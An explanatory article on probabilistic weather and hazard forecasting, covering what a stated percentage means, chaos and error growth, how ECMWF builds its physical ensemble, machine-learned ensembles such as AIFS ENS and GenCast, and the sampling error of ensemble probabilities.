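# Ensemble forecasting and what a stated chance of rain or other hazard means

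## What a percentage forecast has to specify

A probabilistic forecast gives the percentage chance that something will happen. A categorical forecast ("rain tomorrow", "a high of 82°F") states an outcome without any uncertainty. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer by the storm researchers Doswell and Brooks, treats the categorical forecast as a probability forecast that allows only two values, 0 and 100%. The US weather service began giving the public chances of rain nationwide in the mid-1960s, and forecasters now attach percentages to warm winters, hurricanes, floods and earthquakes as well. Forecasters arrive at these percentages in quite different ways.

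A percentage forecast means little until the forecaster has specified three things. The first is the event being forecast, which needs a threshold, a place or area, and a time window. The second is the information behind the percentage. The third is the reference class, the set of cases in which the event should happen at the stated rate. The table gives typical conventions for four forecasts: a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, a 40% chance of a warmer than normal winter, a 1% chance of a flood in any year, and a 70% chance of a large earthquake within 30 years.

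| Statement | Event | Information | Reference class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of rain tomorrow | At least 0.01 inch at any one point in the forecast area, within a stated period of hours | The latest observations and model runs | Days that looked like this one the evening before |
| 40% chance of a warmer than normal winter | December–February average temperature in the warmest third of the 1991–2020 winters, at a given place | The state of the tropical Pacific, model runs, recent trends | Winters with a similar outlook |
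| 1% yearly chance of a flood | Flow above a fixed level at one point on a river, in any one year | The record of past yearly peaks | Years on the same river, with climate and land use unchanged |
| 70% chance of a large earthquake in 30 years | At least one earthquake above a stated magnitude, somewhere in a named region | Dates of past earthquakes, rates of movement on the faults | 30-year periods with the faults in a similar state, of which the record holds very few |

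### The event

In the United States, the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the chance of rain as the probability that at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimetre) will fall at any given point during a period of 1 to 12 hours. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*, a figure for a whole county applies to each point in it, and a forecaster using a different threshold, such as 1 cm, has to state it.

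News reports of earthquake forecasts often leave out part of the forecast's definition. The Japanese government puts the chance of a "megaquake" on the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off the country's Pacific coast, at 60 to 90% or higher within 30 years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026). That forecast has a place and a time window but no magnitude. In the early 2000s, the United States Geological Survey (USGS) specified all three when it forecast a 67% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years.

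Readers can't compare two percentages without those parts, because the chance of nearly anything rises with the area and time allowed for it. For example, Doswell and Brooks put the chance of a tornado somewhere in the United States over a year at practically 100%. They put the chance of one in a given square mile of Hale County, Texas, between 5 and 6 p.m. on 28 May at well below 1%, even though the risk there is relatively high at that time of year. The flood and earthquake percentages in the table also cover different periods. If every year carries the same independent chance, a 1% yearly flood has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, and a 70% chance of an earthquake over 30 years is about 4% a year. The earthquake is therefore about four times as likely as the flood in any one year, although the stated percentages differ by a factor of 70.

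### The information and the reference class

The same event can have several percentages at once, depending on what the person stating them knows. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what such numbers can mean, concludes that the probability of an individual event is never absolute but always relative to specified information. Forecasters routinely work this way. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026), issued in August, covers the following winter and carries a notice that new outlooks will replace it in September. A changed percentage in September would not show that the August one was a mistake, because the forecasters would have another month of ocean temperatures to use.

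Forecasters usually leave out the reference class, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Both readings fit his statement because it didn't specify a reference class. When people are given such a percentage for one person or one day, they fill in a class for themselves, and pedestrians asked about rain filled in several different ones.

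The event and the reference class are separate pieces of information, and NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity your weather questions answered* (2014) includes an explanation of each. Eli Jacks of the National Weather Service explained a 20% chance of rain by describing the event, which is measurable rain at any specific point in the forecast area. Jason Samenow, a meteorologist at the Washington Post, gave the reference class when he said that measurable rain falls in two of every ten weather situations like this one.

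### Climatology, the baseline

Climatology is how often the event happened in some past base period, and it serves as the forecast when nothing else is known. Doswell and Brooks call it a "know-nothing" forecast, without meaning to disparage it. A forecaster who cannot tell whether tomorrow is more or less dangerous than an average day for the place and season should give the average. The further ahead the date is, the closer the best available forecast comes to climatology. For a tornado in one square mile of Hale County on a date next May, nothing better than climatology is available.

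Comparing a forecast with the baseline also shows how much information it adds. A 30% chance of rain is a fairly dry forecast for Seattle in December and a very wet one for Phoenix in June. A 40% chance of a warm winter is less than even but seven points above the baseline of 33%, because "warm" here means the warmest of three equally frequent categories. When forecasters see no reason to depart from the baseline, US outlooks use the label "equal chances". NOAA's *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* (2026), the October outlook from the weather service's parent agency, uses that label for winter temperatures in Hawaii and much of the Southwest. The 1% flood is based on climatology alone, without regard to current conditions such as this year's snowpack.

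Climatology depends on the base period. US outlooks define "normal" using 1991–2020. The Climate Prediction Center's forecasters found that the last 15 autumns had been warmer than that base across much of the country, by enough that they used the trend to help set their autumn percentages. In a warming climate, a 33% baseline chance of a warm season is probably too low, even before forecasters consult any models.

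### Three readings of one rain forecast

Suppose a forecaster says on Tuesday evening that Albany, New York, has a 30% chance of measurable rain on Wednesday afternoon. The event is clear enough, but philosophers of probability have long disputed what the 30% measures. Each of the three main answers has some difficulty with the fact that this Wednesday will happen only once.

On the frequency reading, 30% is the share of cases with rain in some class of cases that includes Wednesday. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the standard meteorological meaning as some rain falling the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. But a class containing only this Wednesday will have a rain frequency of either 0 or 100%, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who based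 his theory of probability on frequencies, accepted the consequence and held that the probability of death of one particular person has no meaning. To get 30%, one has to place Wednesday in a larger class, and there are many to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that April afternoons in Albany are wet 25% of the time, those with a west wind 30%, and those with a west wind and falling pressure 45%. Wednesday may belong to all three classes. A narrower class contains more similar cases but fewer of them, and since no two cold fronts bring exactly the same weather, as Doswell and Brooks point out, the narrowing has no natural stopping point short of Wednesday itself.

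On the degree-of-belief reading, a 30% chance of rain measures how confident the forecaster is that it will rain. This is usually made exact with a bet: 30 cents is the price at which she would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The reading works for a single Wednesday, since people often bet on events that happen only once. It also allows a colleague with the same charts to pay 45 cents. Doswell and Brooks hold that neither forecaster is wrong and that one is merely more certain of rain. But the laws of probability require only that each forecaster's prices be consistent. If she pays 30 cents for the rain ticket, she must value the no-rain ticket at 70 cents, or an opponent could arrange a set of bets on which she loses whatever the weather does. Prices of 95 and 5 cents would be equally consistent. Consistency therefore doesn't give someone deciding whether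 to carry an umbrella a reason to rely on her forecast, and neither does the weather on a single afternoon.

On the model reading, 30% is a quantity inside a model, such as the share of simulated Wednesdays on which it rains in Albany, if it rains on 15 out of 50. Dawid calls such numbers formal probabilities, and finds it remarkable how little statisticians discuss what they mean. The 30% is true of the simulations, but applying it to the real Albany takes a further assumption. With a biased coin the assumption is easy to spell out, because a model that gives every toss a 30% chance of heads also implies that the share of heads will settle at 30% over many tosses, and anyone can toss the coin to check. Weather has no such series of identical trials. One can imagine rerunning the whole history of the Earth's weather thousands of times and counting the rainy Wednesdays. Dawid allows that this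 picture may help people grasp a number, but judges it "closer to science fiction than to real science".

A forecaster can base her degree of belief on a frequency under one condition, which explains much of how working forecasters talk. Dawid sets out the relevant theorem, by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose the forecaster regards a long series of days as interchangeable, meaning that she gives the same probability to every sequence with the same number of wet and dry days, whatever their order. She must then believe that the share of wet days will settle at some value, and if she learned that value, she should adopt it as her degree of belief that any single day will be wet. The condition is fragile because it depends on what she knows. If she learns that a front has stalled over Albany, she can no longer treat Wednesday as interchangeable with the other days, so her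 information determines which days belong in the reference class.

### Model runs and past cases

Forecasters get their percentages from two kinds of counting, one of which is counting model runs. Recht (2026) describes this method in *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*, notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and in weather models small differences at the start grow into large ones. Forecasters therefore estimate a range of starting states consistent with the measurements, draw a few dozen from it, and run the model from each. The resulting set of forecasts is an ensemble. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, the raw figure is 80%. Recht doubts that this is yet a valid probability, because the modelling assumptions introduce biases. Weather agencies adjust such figures based on past events.

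In the other kind of counting, forecasters pick out cases from the historical record that resemble the present one and see how often the event followed. This requires no physics, but there are never enough cases of rare events. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 years of measurements, so the direct count will often be zero. Hydrologists instead fit a curve to the yearly peaks and use it to estimate the size of the 1% flood. Seismologists with only a few dated earthquakes on a fault have to assume a rule for how the chance of another changes with time. A percentage derived from history can thus also depend on a model, though a statistical one rather than a simulation of the atmosphere or a fault.

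A count of model runs is unreliable when the model itself is off, for instance if it produces drizzle too readily, and a count of past cases is unreliable when the cases are few or the world has since changed. The Climate Prediction Center's forecasters faced a shortage of past cases in August 2026, during a strong El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific). The autumns of the most similar past events ranged from cold in the eastern half of the country to warm almost from coast to coast.

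Most seasonal percentages combine ensembles with past records. For the following winter, the same forecasters weighed several ensembles against averages over past El Niño years, the individual years that matched most closely, and recent trends. Their "33 to 40 percent" chance of a warm winter in much of the Mississippi Valley was based partly on two of the closest matches having been warm there. Forecasters rely partly on their own judgement to decide how much weight to give each source.

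### Why one outcome cannot refute 30%

Neither rain nor dry weather in Albany on Wednesday afternoon would show that the 30% forecast was wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100%. Doswell and Brooks note that a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred occasions and sees rain on ten of them has done exactly what was asked.

A single outcome is weak evidence about which of two forecasters is better. If one gave a 30% chance of rain and the other 60%, rain was twice as probable under the second forecast, and a dry afternoon was 1.75 times as probable under the first. Ten forecasts do not help much, because a forecaster whose 30% is exactly right will still see six or more wet days in ten about one time in twenty, if the days are independent. Over a hundred such forecasts, the number of wet days should fall between about 21 and 39, and sixty would be strong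 evidence that 30% was too low. Forecasters are calibrated if their percentages match the observed frequencies in this way, and checking this takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

*Probability forecasting in meteorology* identifies the field as distinctive for its very large sets of probability forecasts, including rain forecasts, that researchers have evaluated in detail. Smith (2014), in *Distinguishing Uncertainty, Diversity and Insight*, calls such cases "weather-like" because they have a large archive of forecasts paired with outcomes, and a model stays in use for far longer than it takes to see whether a forecast came true. A seasonal forecaster can check only one winter a year. The Nankai Trough forecast will have a single outcome, known by the mid-2050s, and a megaquake before then would be consistent with a probability of 60%, 90% or much less than 60%. Seismologists therefore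 argue mainly about the fault data and models behind such numbers, as they have with the San Francisco figure.

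## How an ensemble of forecasts is produced

Forecasters deliberately vary the members of an ensemble to reflect their uncertainty about the present atmosphere and about their own model. The number of members that predict rain is a reliable guide to its chance only to the extent that these variations match that uncertainty. The method goes back to a discovery about simple equations.

### Why forecasts with nearly the same start drift apart

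Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. Their variables are the strength of the overturning motion, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always lead to the same result. Lorenz solved them on a computer and found that the fluid changed its direction of circulation at irregular intervals and never settled into a cycle.

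Lorenz inferred from the lack of a cycle that small differences must grow. A system whose values stay within bounds will eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same course as last time and keep repeating itself. Lorenz concluded that nobody could forecast the weather in detail beyond some point without knowing the present state exactly. His equations could not show how far ahead that point was, and he allowed that it might be a few days or a few centuries.

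He also gave a much simpler rule with the same behaviour that is easy to work by hand. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is below 0.5. If the number is above 0.5, the rule subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. Suppose that a value above 0.5 means "wet", and that an instrument reads 0.306 but may be off by 0.004 either way. The table shows what happens to five starting values that all fit the reading.

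| Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.302 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.336 | 0.672 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| 0.304 | 0.784 | 0.864 | 0.272 | 0.544 | 0.912 | 0.176 |
| 0.306 | 0.776 | 0.896 | 0.208 | 0.416 | 0.832 | 0.336 |
| 0.308 | 0.768 | 0.928 | 0.144 | 0.288 | 0.576 | 0.848 |
| 0.310 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.256 | 0.512 | 0.592 | 0.672 |
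| **Wet members** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest member starts at 0.008 and doubles at every step up to the sixth. The forecast is still certain at steps 4 and 5 because all the members lie on the same side of 0.5. From step 6 they disagree, and the share of wet members moves around 50%, which is the rule's climatology, or long-run frequency of wet steps. Someone who ran only the middle value would forecast "dry" at step 8 with no sign that three of the five runs were wet. Halving the instrument's error delays the disagreement by only one step, and cutting the error a thousandfold delays it by ten.

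Errors in weather models grow in much the same way, though more slowly. Leutbecher and Palmer (2008), in *Ensemble forecasting*, compared 180 pairs of forecasts of the large-scale flow about five kilometres up, from the winter of 2005–06. The two forecasts in each pair started 12 hours apart and predicted conditions at the same moment. At first, the difference between them doubled in about two days. After about 20 days, they were almost as different as two states picked at random from the climatology.

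The two-week limit that meteorologists often quote for detailed forecasts is an average, and Palmer, in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, stresses how much the rate of error growth varies. In Lorenz's three equations, and in the atmosphere, this rate depends on the state, whereas the doubling rule treats every small error alike. Forecasts from some starting points barely diverge, while those from others diverge very rapidly. In October 1987 a storm with hurricane-force gusts hit southern England after a forecast of a fairly quiet day. Palmer argues that better models can't remove such failures, and may even reproduce the responsible instability more faithfully. Knowing that the 1987 forecast was unreliable would not have been enough reason to warn of a storm unless some of the forecasts had contained one.

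### From one forecast to many

In *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed handling uncertain starting conditions by applying the deterministic equations of the atmosphere to a probability distribution of starting states instead of a single state. An exact equation governs how such a distribution changes, since the total probability stays at 100% and only moves between states. Leutbecher and Palmer judge it impractical to solve this equation numerically for as few as 100 variables. Epstein therefore used an approximation, which Lewis (2014), in *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction*, describes as computing the mean and variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. In a test on a small set of equations, his forecasts had clearly smaller squared errors than single forecasts. They also took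 far more computing, and a model with a billion variables, about the size of today's largest, would have roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ variances and covariances to compute.

Leith (1974) examined a substitute that needs less computing, the Monte Carlo method, in which the forecaster runs the ordinary model from a limited sample of starting states. Using a theory of two-dimensional turbulence, he estimated that with roughly the observations of the time, the method would considerably improve wind forecasts at two to five days. With the satellites he hoped for in the 1980s, the largest gain would come at six to ten days. Much of this gain came from averaging the runs, which smooths away small features that they cannot predict accurately. Leith was therefore arguing for a better single forecast, and percentages were a further use of the same runs.

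The method did not specify where the different starting states should come from, and the simplest option was to reuse old ones. From November 1985 the UK Met Office made monthly forecasts from seven runs, started from consecutive estimates of the atmosphere 12 hours apart, and turned them into probabilities of different circulation patterns. Palmer, who worked on the system, believes it was the first real-time probabilistic ensemble forecast from a numerical model. A half-day difference in age matters little for a forecast of the coming month but a lot for a forecast of a particular day next week, and the oldest of 30 such runs would have started more than two weeks ago.

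In the 1980s, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation based in Reading, England, tried adding random noise to its latest estimate of the state of the atmosphere. The resulting forecasts were too similar to be useful, according to Buizza and Richardson in *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*. Palmer recounts that Tony Hollingsworth, ECMWF's head of research, found that the noise died away before it could grow because it varied independently from point to point, and weather models smooth out features that small.

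Both ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) began running ensembles operationally in 1992, after finding ways to choose disturbances that grow. ECMWF produced its first on 24 November, with 33 members and a range of ten days, and then issued them three times a week (Barkmeijer, 2012, *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*). NCEP used a procedure called breeding. Its forecasters added a random disturbance to the estimated state and ran the model with and without it for 6 to 24 hours. They then shrank the difference between the two runs to the size of a typical error in the estimate, added it to the next estimate, and repeated the cycle. After several cycles, the fastest-growing patterns dominated the disturbance. ECMWF used a different calculation, which it still runs.

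### The ECMWF ensemble in 2026

*IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the version of the ensemble that ECMWF introduced in May 2026, which has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed member, the control. The members start at midnight and noon, Universal Time, and run to 15 days ahead on a global grid with points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. Each member takes 2,880 steps of seven and a half minutes. An ocean model exchanges information with the atmospheric model every hour. A separate ensemble of 100 perturbed members and a control runs daily on a coarser grid, out to 46 days.

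Using 50 members is a compromise between better probabilities and limited computer time. Buizza and Richardson report that about ten members are enough for a good average forecast, but that increasing the number to about 50 clearly improves the probabilities. Beyond 50, the gain is smaller on average but can still matter for rare events. Each extra member uses computer time that could be used for a finer grid, and a forecast loses value if it takes much more than an hour to produce.

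ECMWF makes its ensemble members differ by varying the observations, adding patterns chosen for their fast growth to the starting conditions, and randomly altering the model's physics while it runs.

### Perturbed observations

A forecast starts from an analysis, the best available estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Forecasting centres make it by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis. The observations have errors and gaps, and the short forecast contains errors from both the model and the previous analysis.

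To estimate the uncertainty in the analysis, ECMWF repeats the whole procedure 50 times, in what it calls an ensemble of data assimilations. Each time, it adds random noise to the observations, scaled to the estimated error of each type. If a thermometer with a typical error of half a degree reads 10.0°C, one assimilation may receive 9.6°C and another 10.3°C. ECMWF also perturbs the model physics. The 50 results should be close together where accurate observations are plentiful and further apart where they are scarce. Their spread reflects that day's observing network, which random noise added at the end would not.

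The timing is awkward. ECMWF runs the 50 assimilations on a delayed schedule to make sure they get enough computing capacity, so it has to start its members from six-hour forecasts made with the previous round. Those forecasts lack the newest observations. ECMWF therefore shifts the whole group so that its average agrees with the latest unperturbed analysis:

starting state of member *k* = assimilation member *k* + (unperturbed analysis − average of the assimilation members)

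If the 50 members average 9°C at some place and the latest analysis has 10°C, every member goes up by one degree, so a member at 7°C starts at 8°C. The shift leaves the differences between members unchanged. Above ground, ECMWF has since May 2026 applied the shift only to patterns broader than about 250 km, keeping each member's own finer detail. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, the change addresses problems with the starting state of tropical cyclones.

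If the noise accurately represented every source of error, the 50 assimilations would be a fair sample of the possible starting states. ECMWF reports that experiments with these perturbations alone have not produced such a sample. The perturbations contain errors that have grown in the recent past, so ECMWF adds patterns that will grow in the next two days.

### Singular vectors

A singular vector is a small change to the analysis that grows as much as possible within a fixed time, here 48 hours. Write *x* for a small change to the analysis and *Mx* for what it has become two days later, where *M* stands for a simplified version of the model in which doubling a change doubles its effect. The leading singular vector is the *x* that maximises

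size of *Mx* ÷ size of *x*

Size here means total energy, a sum of the squared changes in wind, temperature, surface pressure and (in the current version) humidity, weighted to put them in the same units. Each later singular vector maximises the same ratio among patterns that have no component along the earlier ones. ECMWF computes 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and five more for each of several regions around tropical cyclones.

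The computer finds the fastest-growing patterns without trying every possible one. It runs the simplified model forwards over the two days, then runs a companion model, the adjoint, backwards, and repeats the pair until those patterns stand out. The simplified model is accurate enough for only a day or two on large scales, because real disturbances soon grow too big for their effects to stay proportional to their size. The 48 hours are therefore a compromise, long enough to find patterns that will still matter later in the forecast and short enough for the calculation to be roughly right.

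ECMWF then combines the vectors using random weights drawn from a bell curve, with different weights for each member, and adds the result to that member's starting state. It caps the weights at three standard deviations because a very large disturbance can make the model unstable.

A made-up example shows why fast-growing patterns work where random noise failed. Suppose the atmosphere could differ from the analysis in 1,000 independent directions (the real model has about a billion), and that in two days a disturbance grew tenfold along one of them and halved along the others. Random noise of total size 1 would put only about 0.03 into the growing direction. After two days that part would be 0.3, the rest would have shrunk to 0.5, and the total would be about 0.6, smaller than at the start. A disturbance of size 1 placed entirely in the growing direction would reach 10.

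The true errors of the analysis probably lean towards the growing directions, because centres start each analysis from a short forecast, in which growing errors have had time to grow and shrinking ones to fade. Buizza and Richardson give this as the rationale for breeding. If the true errors were instead spread evenly over all directions, as the noise is, the noise would be the right choice and the forecasts would be as safe as they look.

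When the members of a small random ensemble stay close together, a forecaster can't tell whether the weather is easy to predict that day or the members have missed the direction in which the real error lies. ECMWF also argues that starting from the growing directions makes the second case rarer. It cites a case published in 1993 in which singular vectors captured a major shift to a blocked flow (a stalled weather pattern that diverts the usual westerly winds) and random perturbations did not. It also cites a comparison in a simplified atmosphere, where a small spread among a few singular-vector members reliably indicated a small spread in a much larger random ensemble.

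The evidence against singular vectors comes mostly from simulations in which researchers know the true distribution of starting errors. Leutbecher and Palmer review three of these studies. One found that singular vectors, breeding and perturbed observations gave equally good average forecasts. Another found that sampling the true distribution gave more consistent probabilities, though the advantage was largest early in the forecast and marginal by about day five. A third, using Lorenz's three equations, concluded that forecasters shouldn't select fast-growing errors if the true distribution is available. It isn't available for the real atmosphere, and the case for singular vectors depends on that. If the ensemble of data assimilations ever represented all the errors properly, ECMWF would have little reason to keep singular vectors.

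### Perturbed physics

Even a perfect analysis would leave errors in the forecast, because the model is approximate. A thunderstorm's updraught is narrower than a 9 km grid box, so the model can't simulate it directly and instead uses a formula that estimates the average effect of such storms on the box. Other formulas handle cloud, radiation, turbulence, the exchange of heat and moisture with the ground, and the drag of mountains on the wind. These formulas, called parametrisations, contain quantities whose correct values nobody knows exactly and which probably vary from one situation to another.

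ECMWF's early ensembles left out model error because initial errors seemed to dominate. When two centres' forecasts disagreed, a difference in their analyses was usually the cause. The Canadian weather service, whose ensemble began in 1995, was the first to represent model error, and ECMWF followed in the late 1990s. An ensemble that leaves it out tends to be too narrow. Leutbecher and Palmer noted in 2008 that the three main operational ensembles all had too little spread after about five days, and suggested that poorly represented model error might be the cause. It is hard to say how much each source contributes, because the model helps to make the analysis and so its faults also affect the starting state.

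The scheme ECMWF has used since November 2024 randomly changes 27 elements inside the parametrisations. Each element has its own probability distribution, centred on the unperturbed model's value, and its own random map. The map combines a pattern that varies over about 1,000 km and three days with one that varies over about 3,000 km and 30 days. In one member, the convection formula may produce stronger convection than standard over western Europe for the first few days, while in another it produces weaker convection there and stronger convection over the Atlantic. The previous scheme perturbed the combined output of the formulas. ECMWF replaced it because changing the uncertain elements themselves gives similar skill and is more consistent with the physics.

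### Why the members are not a random sample

Leutbecher and Palmer define a perfect ensemble as one in which the members and the real atmosphere are independent draws from the same distribution. Someone shown all 51 states without labels could then pick out the real one only by luck. ECMWF's ensemble aims at this standard, but its members are not random draws from a known distribution. Its designers take the singular-vector perturbations only from fast-growing directions and set their size by trial so that the members spread by a suitable amount. They have also adjusted the physics to correct the spread. The May 2026 version reduces the spread of wind near the ground, which had been too large.

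Averaged over many forecasts, the control is more accurate than any single perturbed member, although ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, a guide for forecasters, describes it as one equally valid member among the others. The control starts from the best estimate, and every perturbation moves a member away from that estimate, usually in the wrong direction. On any given day, some perturbed member may well do better, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

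The design produces a spread that varies with the weather. At midnight on 26 August 2005, the possible tracks of Hurricane Katrina in the ECMWF ensemble were widely scattered. Twelve hours later they were much closer together, and the storm followed a path close to the most common one, making landfall near New Orleans on 29 August. Leutbecher and Palmer also checked 89 ensemble forecasts from early 2006 across the northern mid-latitudes. At five and ten days, the spread predicted the typical error of the ensemble average fairly well. At two days, the error was smaller than the spread implied when the spread was large, and larger than implied when the spread was small. These results come from a version without the ensemble of data assimilations, which ECMWF added in 2010.

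### Ensembles from machine-learned models

A machine-learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. The training data come mostly from a reanalysis, a record made by running one modern data assimilation system over decades of old observations. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state some hours later, and training adjusts its weights until the prediction is close to what followed. Using each prediction as the next input extends the forecast to any number of days.

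A neural network trained in the simplest way, to minimize average squared error, produces poor ensemble members. If a given situation has led to 10 mm of rain at some place half the time and none the other half, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 5 mm, an amount that never fell. Over many steps, such a model produces overly smooth weather, and it gives the same forecast every time it starts from the same state. Developers have found two main ways to produce varied, realistic members.

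GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2024, is a diffusion model, like many image generators. Its developers added noise to past states of the atmosphere and trained the network to remove it, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, the system starts with pure noise and refines it in stages into a weather map for 12 hours ahead. Different starting noise produces a different map. In the example above, about half the maps should have 10 mm of rain and half none. The system feeds each map back in to forecast the next 12 hours, and 30 such steps make one 15-day ensemble member.

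The developers trained GenCast on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2018 and tested its forecasts for 2019 against those of ECMWF's physical ensemble, which then had a grid spacing of about 18 km. They scored both on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and GenCast did better on 97.2% of them. It also did better on extreme heat and wind and on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Producing one 15-day member took about eight minutes on a single specialised chip. ECMWF has since halved the grid spacing and replaced the scheme for perturbing the physics, so the 97.2% does not apply to the version of May 2026.

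ECMWF chose the other method for its own machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, which became operational in July 2025. *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how the developers inject random noise into the network itself. During training, the network makes four forecasts from the same case, each with different noise. The developers score the four together with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how well a set of forecasts matches what happened. When similar situations can have different outcomes, four identical forecasts score badly over many cases, and so do four that are spread too widely. Training therefore turns the noise into differences between forecasts that are about as large as the real uncertainty. In the rain example, a network that splits its members between 0 and 10 mm gets a better score than one that always forecasts 5 mm.

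Google DeepMind took a similar approach with FGN (functional generative network), the model behind WeatherNext 2, which Google released in November 2025. A short list of random numbers alters the network over the whole globe at once, so that changes in one place are consistent with those in another. FGN also uses several separately trained networks to reflect uncertainty about the model itself. Its developers trained it only on the accuracy of the forecast at each location, yet its members have realistic patterns across regions. Google reported that WeatherNext 2 beat its predecessor, also a machine-learned model, on 99.9% of the variables and lead times tested. This figure does not compare WeatherNext 2 with a physical ensemble.

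AIFS ENS runs every six hours with 50 members on a grid of about 25 km. It produces a 15-day forecast in 60 six-hour steps. A forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and uses a tiny fraction of the energy of a physical run. AIFS ENS outperforms ECMWF's physical ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability in the medium range, according to ECMWF, which reported gains of up to 20% on some measures at launch.

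The network's weaknesses are mostly in the details. ECMWF's guidance from before the May 2026 upgrade lists a spread that is slightly too large, very small rainfall amounts that appear far too often, and cloud fields that look blocky after the start of the forecast. Some windstorms are weaker than in the physical ensemble, although the network generally forecasts temperature extremes better. In high mountains such as the Andes, it sometimes produces absurd values for levels below the ground, with an enormous spread unrelated to the weather. Its wind, temperature and pressure are also less likely to be physically consistent with one another. It forecasts in six-hour steps, so it can't provide hourly values.

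ECMWF and the US agency NOAA both run machine-learned ensembles alongside their physical ones. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade added waves and snow cover to its machine-learned forecasts. NOAA put a machine-learned ensemble of 31 members, called AIGEFS, into operation in December 2025. It also began combining these with the 31 members of its physical ensemble to form a 62-member ensemble called HGEFS. NOAA reported that AIGEFS forecasts stayed skillful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than those of the physical ensemble, and that the combined ensemble did better than either on most measures. The single machine-learned forecast that NOAA introduced at the same time was worse than its physical model at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

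### What a member is when the model has learned from past weather

A physics-based model produces each ensemble member by solving the equations of motion from one possible starting state, with one possible setting of the uncertain physics. If it rains in Albany in that member, a forecaster can trace the rain back to a front, and the front back to the starting state. A member from a machine-learned model is a random draw from the outcomes that the network has learned to associate with states like the present one. Forty years of states at six-hour intervals provide about 58,000 training examples of a state and what followed.

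The draw still differs from the analogue method, in which forecasters pick a similar past day and copy what came next. No past state of the whole globe closely matches today's, so the network has to combine what it has learned about fronts, jet streams and mountains from many days. Training cases with similar inputs ended differently partly because the reanalysis contains errors and partly because a 25 km grid leaves out smaller features, and the noise has to represent all of this. AIFS ENS still gets its different starting states from the ensemble of data assimilations and singular vectors, which need a physical model. Its control starts from the unperturbed analysis, but the network injects noise into that run too, so it is not an unperturbed forecast like the physical control.

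Both kinds of ensemble are tuned to past errors. ECMWF adjusts the size of the singular-vector perturbations by trial until the spread suits the errors it has seen, and the training of AIFS ENS does the same automatically with far more adjustable numbers. The spread of either ensemble therefore depends on past errors being a guide to future ones. This is a stronger assumption for the network, which has only its training examples to rely on when the weather goes beyond anything in them. The physics-based model also has the equations of motion, which still hold in such weather, though its parametrisations may not.

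## From a count of model runs to a probability

Forecasters turn an ensemble into a percentage by counting members. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, a page of its guide for forecasters, treats the chance of an event as the share of members in which it occurs. This share is the raw ensemble probability. If 17 of ECMWF's 50 perturbed members produce at least 2 mm of rain in Albany between noon and midnight on Wednesday, the raw ensemble probability is 34%.

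The same 50 members give a percentage for any event that can be defined from the model's output. The chance of strong gusts and rain together is the share of members that have both. In an example from ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products*, Munich has a 31% chance of gusts of at least 10 metres a second with at least 2 mm of rain. This figure can't be calculated from the separate chances of wind and rain, because if 40% of the members are windy and 40% are wet, the share that are both could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

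The count doesn't show why the members disagree. ECMWF points out that a 25% chance of more than 5 mm may reflect a day of scattered showers or a band of frontal rain whose arrival is uncertain.

Fifty members are also a small sample. Another 50, made in the same way, might have included 14 wet ones, or 20. If the members are independent draws, a share *p* from *M* members has a standard error of

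√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *M*)

With *p* at 0.34 and *M* at 50, the standard error is 0.067, or about 7 percentage points. About two times in three, the share will fall within 7 points of what an unlimited ensemble of the same kind would give. Halving the error takes four times as many members. The difference between two successive forecasts has a standard error of about 9 points, so a rise from 34% at midnight to 42% at noon may be due to chance.

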